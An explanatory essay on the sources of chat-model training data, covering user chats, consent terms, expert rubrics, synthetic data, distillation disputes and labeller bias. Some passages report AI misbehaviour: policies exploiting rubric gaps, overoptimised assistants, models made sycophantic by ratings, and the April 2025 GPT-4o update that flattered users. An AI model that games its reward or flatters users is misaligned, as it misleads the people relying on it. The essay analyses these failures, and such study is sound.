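Chatbot users produce realistic prompts in enormous numbers. Some of the first open developers to use these prompts found them on ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The makers of Vicuna, an open model, fine-tuned it on these transcripts. Users wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers, so training on the transcripts is a form of distillation. Another collection, InstructWild v2, contains more than 110,000 instructions that users had shared on Twitter, GitHub, Discord and elsewhere. Ma and colleagues think that users tend to share unusual, high-quality exchanges, which helps variety but probably leaves out many dull, everyday requests.

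Shared transcripts contain no comparisons. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects them by giving visitors free access to many models. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad" before learning the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, and found that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings.

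The site was getting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day at the time, so matching Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have taken two to four years. The votes were also spread over more than 50 models, whereas a developer wants comparisons between answers from its own models.

A company with a popular chatbot can collect feedback directly from its users. The simplest method is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each click rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry loss, but some training methods can use single ratings. ChatGPT also sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Lambert reproduces one of these screens, where the two answers are so similar that choosing between them provides little information.

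These users understand their own questions, but nothing obliges them to read both answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect the careless ones. The company takes the two answers from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. If an attentive user would pick A's answer with probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

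$$P(\text{picks A})=\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 for a user who always reads carefully and 0 for one who clicks at random. If $\mu=0.7$, a careful user picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and a random clicker 50%. The company can therefore estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices, without reading the prompts, and discard the choices of careless users. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the remaining choices.

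The method needs a long record for each user. It takes about 25 choices to distinguish a 70% preference from random choice with reasonable confidence, and the average Arena visitor had cast fewer than three votes. The method can also misclassify people with unusual taste as careless, because someone who reads everything and sincerely prefers B half the time leaves the same voting record as someone who reads nothing. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem.

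### Whether users have agreed

Arena's visitors must accept terms that let the site publish their conversations. OpenAI took InstructGPT's customer prompts from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it repeatedly notified customers that it could train on their data. It took at most 200 prompts from each user, filtered out personal information and left out data from customers' finished products. Meta used no data from its own users for Llama 2.

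Since then, training on consumers' chats has become common. On 2 December 2026, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a small tracker, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as training on users' data by default, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had turned on a setting to allow it. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic describes this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Users do have to answer the question, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* notes that the switch is already on when a new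 user reaches it, so anyone who clicks through without changing it has agreed.

The table gives the terms for personal accounts, based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). The entry on Meta in the US relies on BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?*, which is less authoritative.

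| Company | How to stop training on new chats | How long the company keeps chats | What else it may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opt out in the settings or privacy portal, or use temporary chats | No period given | The whole conversation, if the user rates an answer |
| Anthropic | Turn off the model-improvement setting, or use incognito chats | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Conversations with rated answers, kept for up to 5 years; chats flagged for safety review |
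| Google | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use temporary chats | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years for chats that staff have reviewed | Feedback, along with up to 24 hours of recent chats |
| Meta | File an objection form in the EU; no general opt-out in the US | No period given | Private messages that anyone in a conversation shares with Meta's AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default.

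Even if a user has opted out of training at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, rating an answer gives the company permission to train on that conversation. The rating, such as a thumbs-down, also adds a human judgment to the data.

Opting out also has little effect on chats that a company has already used. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, it does not remove a user's old chats from models that the company has already trained or from training that has already started. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read even if the user deletes them.

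Users who opt out of AI training can also lose features. Turning off Keep Activity disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, the company's email and document software. During the summer of 2026, users who didn't want Google to train AI on their searches had to give up their search history. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, after months of complaints, Google announced on 30 November that it would separate the two settings.

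Meta delayed training on public posts in Europe in 2024 while regulators worked out how the law applied. Meta says a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board affirmed that the company's original approach was legal. However, the Board's opinions guide national regulators in applying the law and are not rulings on one company's conduct.

These policies describe what the companies may do with chats but contain little about what they actually do. A company could use a chat as ordinary text for a model to predict, as a prompt for reinforcement learning or, if the user rated an answer, as preference data. California now requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic list user data, human-generated data and synthetic data but name no specific datasets, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

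Google is more specific than the others about what its reviewers do. They read a selection of Gemini chats, mark poor answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The user supplies a prompt and the reviewer supplies a demonstration, much as customers and labellers did for InstructGPT.

### Professionals who write tasks and rubrics

As models improved, ordinary labellers and users could no longer judge many of their answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how demand shifted to professionals. Around the start of 2025, people in the industry worried that progress was about to level off. Training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much serious work. Software was an exception, because models could learn from automatic checks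 of their code. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics for grading such work.

Suppose a user writes that a landlord is keeping a £900 deposit because of a stain on an eight-year-old carpet, and asks for a letter demanding the money back. A housing lawyer might write this rubric (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Points |
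|---|---|
| Asks for the deposit back and gives the amount | 2 |
| Asks for evidence of what the damage cost | 2 |
| Argues that a carpet of that age had already lost most of its value | 4 |
| Sets a date for a reply | 2 |
| Cites a law or court case that doesn't exist | −5 |

A grader, usually another model if the rubric is for training, decides whether each criterion applies. The score is the total divided by the 10 points available. One letter is forceful and fluent and meets every criterion except the one about the carpet's value, but it cites an imaginary case, so it gets $(2+2+2-5)/10=0.1$. A plainer letter makes the argument about the carpet's value but doesn't set a date, so it gets 0.8. A labeller in a hurry could easily have preferred the first letter. The lawyer knows which argument matters and has to write it down only once, because the grader then applies it to every letter the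 policy produces.

A rubric can score new answers throughout training, whereas comparisons become outdated as the policy changes. A rubric stops being useful once the policy always meets every criterion, because every answer then gets the same score and the policy has nothing to learn from.

This is why AI companies also pay for "stumpers", tasks that current models fail. Workers at Mercor, a data vendor that recruits professionals, find stumpers hard to write because it is hard to predict which tasks a model will fail. For example, a model that can pass an advanced physics exam may still give directions that include a transfer between two train lines that don't connect.

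The professionals' other work covers much of the training process:

- They write ideal answers, which serve as demonstrations, and sometimes explain each step in the style of a model's reasoning.
- They check other people's rubrics, or use them to grade a chatbot's answers.
- On one project, they graded a chatbot's conversations with what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.
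- In "world-building" projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out a piece of office work and produce a hundred or more files. One team played a mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A second team then uses the files to set tasks that a model fails, and writes rubrics for them.

Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. They include chefs, archivists, private detectives and police sergeants. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. Lambert also says that, apart from comparisons, the main uses of human data today are difficult tasks and new prompts.

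Rubrics leave gaps that a policy can exploit. The lawyer's list omits tone, so a letter that insults the landlord could still get full marks, and training on that rubric alone would not reward politeness. Rubrics are also slow to produce. Each one applies to a single task, and writing a prompt with an ideal answer and a rubric can take several hours, while a comparison takes seconds or minutes.

Buyers can't be sure that a person produced the data. Data vendors sell human expertise, so they forbid workers to use AI. But a retail specialist told Dzieza that after the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she asked ChatGPT and Copilot what would stump them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written.

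### What is available to everyone

Very little of this data is public. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets released with models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, including HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers a range of tasks and languages. Data vendors contribute to the shortage because their standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

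Three older collections are still among the best known. Chiang and colleagues compare them:

| Dataset | People who took part | Conversations | Languages | Average prompt, in tokens | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 143 | 338,704 | 1 | 18.9 | 78.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 13,500 | 66,497 | 35 | 36.9 | 214.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 243,329 | 149 | 94.9 | 269.0 |

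The Anthropic figure probably counts the two sides of each comparison separately, since Anthropic's researchers reported about 162,000 comparisons. Arena's prompts are five times as long as Anthropic's, which suggests that people with a real question explain it at greater length than people who are paid to chat. Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 of Arena's 243,329 votes. Even the full set would be about a sixth of what Meta collected for Llama 2.

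All three datasets also compare answers from people or from models that are now years out of date, so an open developer who uses them gets fewer and older comparisons than a company with its own labellers. Lambert finds that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained.

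## How much of the data do models now write and label?

Models now write most demonstrations and nearly all the answers that people or other models compare. Models also make many of those comparisons, though the leading developers don't publish how many. People still set many of the difficult tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

### Growing a training set from 175 tasks

In 2022 GPT-3 wrote about four times as many instructions as there were prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. Software then repeated four steps:

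1. It drew eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two by GPT-3, and had GPT-3 continue the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have only a few possible answers, and everything else.
3. GPT-3 made up an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because starting with the input produced lopsided data. Given a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.
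4. The software discarded malformed examples and any instruction whose wording was too close to one already in the pool. The rest joined the pool.

The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, about 300 instructions for every one that a person had written. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model trained on human data scored 40.8.

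One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and only 54% of the examples had no faults. The model probably improved anyway because it had so much to learn about format. Before training, it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to keep going when it should have stopped. Even a wrong answer could help correct this if it was the right length and kind.

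Human-written examples still helped more when their tasks resembled those in the test. Training GPT-3 on 50,000 such examples from Super-NaturalInstructions raised its score to 49.5, and adding the model-written examples raised it to 51.6.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used text people had already published on the web as the answers and had a model write an instruction for each one. The same model then picked the best pairs for training.

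### Distillation

A model can't easily learn new facts from training data it wrote itself. Most developers therefore get demonstrations from a stronger model, the teacher. They send it a large set of prompts, filter its answers and fine-tune a weaker model, the student, on what is left. Developers use their own models as teachers as well as other people's, and Lambert describes laboratories that train a very large model partly to produce data for the models they sell.

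His figures for three well-known open datasets give an idea of the growth:

| Dataset | Examples | Training tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | About 10 million | About 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Over 1 million | About 500 million | Up to 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | Over 1 million | About 10 billion | Up to 10,000 |

The number of tokens grew a thousandfold in about two years. The number of examples grew roughly 20-fold, and their average length grew roughly 50-fold because OpenThoughts 3 is used to teach a model to write out its reasoning. Few people could write a million worked solutions of that length, and no developer would want to pay them to do it.

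A student model trained on a teacher's text practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. One odd step makes the next more likely. In the theory of imitation learning, a student that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ per step can build up a total loss proportional to $\varepsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. If the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the loss can fall to a level proportional to $\varepsilon L$. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, because the theory assumes that each step is either right or wrong.

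On-policy distillation follows this idea. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then pushes the student towards or away from each token with a strength of

$$A=\ln\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

where $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give that token, based on the text before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the push is +1.6. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.01, the push is −3.0. A comparison yields one judgment about two whole answers, whereas this yields a correction at every token, and the only data it needs is prompts.

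Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all used newer forms of teacher-student training like this. Such training requires the teacher's probabilities, and often a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. A developer that can see only the answers from another company's model has to train its own model to copy them instead.

### Keeping a model's best answers

A developer without a stronger teacher model can use rejection sampling. The model writes many answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. The method resembles best-of-$n$ sampling, except that the selected answers become demonstrations. Meta used it for Llama 2.

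This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 16 attempts, that chance is 81% when $p=0.1$ but less than 2% when $p=0.001$, so the hardest problems rarely enter the training set.

The selection also has to be accurate, especially on hard problems, where more of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only a tenth of the time, half of the accepted answers are wrong, because the model produced nine wrong answers for every correct one.

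### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first large experiment with AI feedback, *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and had two stages.

The first stage made demonstrations. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to provoke it, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model suggested an app. They then asked it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and to rewrite it, and the new answer explained that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers had written 16 principles, and the software picked one at random for each of four rounds of rewriting. With 182,831 prompts, that makes about 731,000 revised answers, none of them written by a person. (The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, leaving them out made little difference.)

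In the second stage, a model compared replies. It received a conversation, two possible replies labelled A and B, and one of the principles, phrased as a question about which reply was less harmful. The software recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, so a label could be "70% A", whereas a human labeller would have had to choose one reply. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

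The reason probably lies in the reward model's loss. If the label gives A a probability of $t$, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(t/(1-t))$. That gap is 0.85 points for a label of 70% and 4.6 for a label of 99%. When the researchers let the judging model reason before it answered, its labels were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the gap to at most 0.41 points, gave better results.

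Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was slightly unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic's earlier labellers had often rewarded replies that dodged the question, while the crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection. The result therefore partly reflects the change of instructions. AI feedback does make such changes easier, since a developer can rewrite a principle and have a model relabel everything instead of collecting human labels again.

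An assistant trained with AI feedback could still be overoptimised. With too much training, it became harsh, or ended replies to hostile prompts by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Human and AI labels compared

Anthropic had mixed human and AI feedback, so its experiment couldn't show which was better. Google researchers tested them separately in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took public sets of paired answers that people had already judged, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. Models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers gave the model each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2. People then evaluated the policies' answers.

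| Test | Supervised model | Policy from human labels | Policy from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the supervised model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the supervised model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In head-to-head comparisons, the policy trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue, so the two did not detectably differ. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

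The judge didn't have to be larger than the policy. With a judge of the same size, the trained policy still beat the supervised model on summaries 68% of the time. In another version, the small judge replaced the reward model, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time, which suggests that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

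These results are good evidence for summaries and short conversations, but they are not conclusive for legal advice or long software projects, where the judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model being trained.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave open developers their first widely used set of AI judgments. It contains 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a group of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. The group deliberately included weak models, because a reward model trained only on strong models' answers would have had little bad writing to learn from. If each style had come with one level of quality, the reward model might also have learned to score style instead of quality.

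A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, on average, across four human datasets. Adding human comparisons to its training raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came from the three datasets that had supplied those comparisons. On the fourth, from WebGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels taught the reward model what particular groups of labellers liked, and it is hard to tell how much those preferences reflected quality in general.

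Models also agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen et al., 2025), three doctoral students and six models judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, and the models 90% to 96%. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias.

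### Tasks with an automatic check

Verifiable rewards remove the need for a judge on tasks where software can recognise success. Software can check final answers in mathematics, run tests on code, and check whether a response follows instructions such as "use exactly three paragraphs". It can't check whether a letter is persuasive, and it can check a mathematical proof only if the model writes it in a suitable form.

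Besides prompts and a way to check the answers, the developer needs problems of suitable difficulty. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and, as with rubrics, the policy learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each of eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success and one failure is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. That is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but under 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. As the model improves, problems that were useful become too easy, and the developer has to find harder ones, which adds to the demand for stumpers.

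Models now write many of the rubrics for other tasks too. In one method Lambert reproduces, a model receives a science question and an ideal answer, and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The ideal answer may be the only human contribution, if a person wrote it.

### The human and synthetic shares

A single percentage for "synthetic data" can mislead, because a person may have supplied the prompt, the answer or the judgment. Separating these gives a clearer picture of four documented projects:

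| Project | Prompts | Answers | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | People | People wrote the demonstrations; models wrote the answers for ranking | People |
| *Constitutional AI* (2022) | A model wrote 77% of the provocative prompts for the first stage | Models | A model made 57% |
| Cui and colleagues (2023) | Roughly a third came from model-written collections | Models | GPT-4 made all of them |
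| Jin and colleagues (2025) | Models | Models | Models |

The figures for recent models are much rougher. Meta hasn't said whether it combined the 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.1 with all 10 million human-annotated ones from Llama 3. If it did, about 70% of the total would be synthetic. NVIDIA trained its recent open models on both AI feedback and human comparisons bought from Scale AI.

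Lambert says models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, because they write better answers than most people can provide in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For comparisons, published experiments keep finding that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, yet leading developers treat their human comparisons as an important advantage over competitors. Human comparisons may give them finer control over how a product behaves, which academic tests would miss. Nobody has published an experiment that would confirm this, and developers may instead be paying for human comparisons out of habit.

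Some developers combine human and model labeling by sending people only the comparisons where their judgment should help most, an approach Wang (2025) proposes in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*.

### Does synthetic data end the need for people?

One objection to training on model-written answers is that the student model learns the teacher's errors along with its correct answers, and a judge model from the same family may miss those errors. Automatic checks address this convincingly where they exist, because a program's test results don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote it. Filtering with another model is less convincing, particularly on hard problems, where a fairly accurate grader can still accept as many wrong answers as right ones.

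Training each model on the previous one's answers also makes the data narrower. Suppose one answer in a thousand has an unusual style, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 answers from the current one. The chance that none of them has that style is 37%, since $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. The next model may then never produce it, in which case neither will its successors. Researchers call the long-run result model collapse. A mild case may have occurred in Llama 2, which got worse at rhyming after Meta trained it only on the previous version's answers.

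Lambert considers model collapse avoidable, and the evidence supports this under the conditions developers work in. Collapse mostly occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Using several teacher models, removing near-duplicates and mixing in human text largely prevent it. Even a small amount of human data can restore a style the model has lost.

Careful prompting also helps. Models that receive only a general request for prompts tend to return similar ones. To get more variety, Jin and colleagues asked for prompts on each of 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees, a list people had compiled for another purpose. For each prompt, 65 models wrote answers, and software sorted these into five groups and kept one from each. Models trained on the result did better than models trained on an open dataset 180 times as large.

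Distillation can help a student model catch up with its teacher, but the developer of the best model has no stronger model to copy. That developer can instead use rejection sampling, same-size judges, verifiable rewards or self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher after receiving extra information. The software company Cursor used a version of self-distillation for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge looked for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserted hints, and training moved the model towards what it would have written with the hint. Each of these methods still needs something more reliable than the model's first attempt, such as a test, a hint or a judgment that is easier than the task.

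So the claim holds for routine demonstrations and tasks with good automatic checks, but it is much weaker for work that only an expert can judge. Researchers also generally relied on human judgments to test whether AI feedback had worked.

### Terms of service and the 2026 disputes

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Developers have long ignored or tested these terms on a small scale, but in 2026 they became the subject of an international dispute.

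In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. It did not object to distillation itself, which it noted leading laboratories routinely use on their own models. It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. If each of those exchanges became a training example, they would amount to six times the synthetic data Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

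In July, US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and researchers replied that there was no evidence for them, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation and extended it to six companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

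The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The error doesn't show that the main accusation is false, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). By mid-October, the US had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A week later,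 *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal in Congress for official guidance on these attacks.

Technical defences may affect the data sooner than the law does. The US agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs would then have to check for deliberate faults as well as ordinary mistakes.

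## Does more data cancel out labellers' errors and biases?

More data cancels out random errors, such as misclicks, because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. But if most labellers share a bias, extra labels only make the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

### What a reward model learns from a 60% preference

Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally correct answers, and 60% of their choices go to the longer one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a score gap of

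$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

in favour of length. If the developer cares only about correctness, the right gap is zero.

With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.20, so the fitted gap will usually fall between 0 and 0.8, and the developer can barely tell the preference from chance. With 100,000 labels, the standard error is 0.006 and the fitted gap will usually fall between 0.39 and 0.42, so the estimate is very precise but still centred on the wrong number.

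Random errors do much less harm than biases. Suppose labellers would pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, but click at random on a quarter of the pairs. The better answer is then chosen 80% of the time, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.4. The better answer still ranks higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

Training the policy then amplifies the labellers' preference. Under InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies that model's odds of giving one answer over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Suppose labellers prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the starting model gives long and short answers equally often. The odds then become about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the longer answer 98% of the time.

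Some of the 60% may simply like detail, though it's impossible to tell from the labels alone. If so, the reward model has learned a real preference, and the other 40% of choices have almost no influence on what the model does.

### Flaws that labellers don't notice

A labeller in a hurry may check an answer's tone and layout and miss a false assumption in the middle of it. An analysis from July 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* by Xing (2026), models this by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

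$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=d+a\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in quality the labeller would find after careful thought, $a$ is the attention the labeller gives it, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the more familiar format. If $d$ is zero, an even split of votes can mean that the answers are equally good ($\Delta=0$) or that one has a serious flaw nobody noticed ($a=0$). An ordinary reward model gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

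When attention is low, the information in each label is proportional to $a^2$, so doubling the attention that labellers give to the difference adds as much information as quadrupling the number of labels. Suppose the developer knows that the gap is 1 point and wants to find out which answer is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 324 labels if $a=0.1$ and at least 32,400 if $a=0.01$, while no number is enough if $a=0$.

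Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three answers have true scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might have the same layout, so C's mistakes stand out beside B, while A is organised differently and is hard to compare with either.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
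| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The better answer wins a majority in every pair. But when labellers compare each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the fit ranks B above A even though A is the better answer. The fitted scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. Collecting a million more labels in the same way would still leave B ranked first.

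Developers can check for this kind of distortion. If every answer has a single score, the log-odds (the left side of the formula above) must add up, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. In the example, the first two leads add up to 2.4, but A's lead over C is only 0.4. Xing ran this check on 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win each. It may also come from pooling different voters and prompts, so it doesn't show that inattention was the cause.

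Checking whether the Bradley–Terry formula fits labellers' choices does not reveal a consistent bias. If labellers give the same bonus to every answer in a familiar format, the log-odds still add up and the formula fits perfectly. A developer therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether a high score reflects quality or the labellers' bias.

### Length, format and flattery

The invented 60% is close to what researchers have measured. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 models and rate the replies. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Leqi and colleagues brought back 530 of them to compare four models without knowing which was which. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. In a choice between two replies, those odds would mean that a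 reply 100 characters longer than the other wins 61% of the time.

One of the four models was a small Llama model that the researchers had trained further, using DPO, on everyone's ratings from the first study. In that study, they had told the models to keep replies under 50 words so that length would not sway people. The trained model's first replies still averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the model it started from. Training on the ratings also made models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, according to scores from another model. People preferred the trained model to the original, but much of its advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length.

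Longer replies can also contain more useful information, so people may be partly right to prefer them. With length held constant, specific, tailored content raised people's ratings about twice as much per point as sycophancy did. Format mattered less. In the 2024 study, Kirk and colleagues found that numbered lists and a closing question raised a reply's score, while line breaks and refusals lowered it, but these features and length together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

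The best-known failure came partly from the feedback of a much larger group, ChatGPT's users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

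OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much the ratings contributed on their own. During testing, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users went well. That trial measured approval, which was also part of what the model had trained on, so a larger trial would probably have given the same result with more confidence.

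### Labellers who use AI

Labellers who use a chatbot without saying so add another shared error. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a rate of about 30% on Prolific, a similar site, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy reduced the rate from 28% to 16%.

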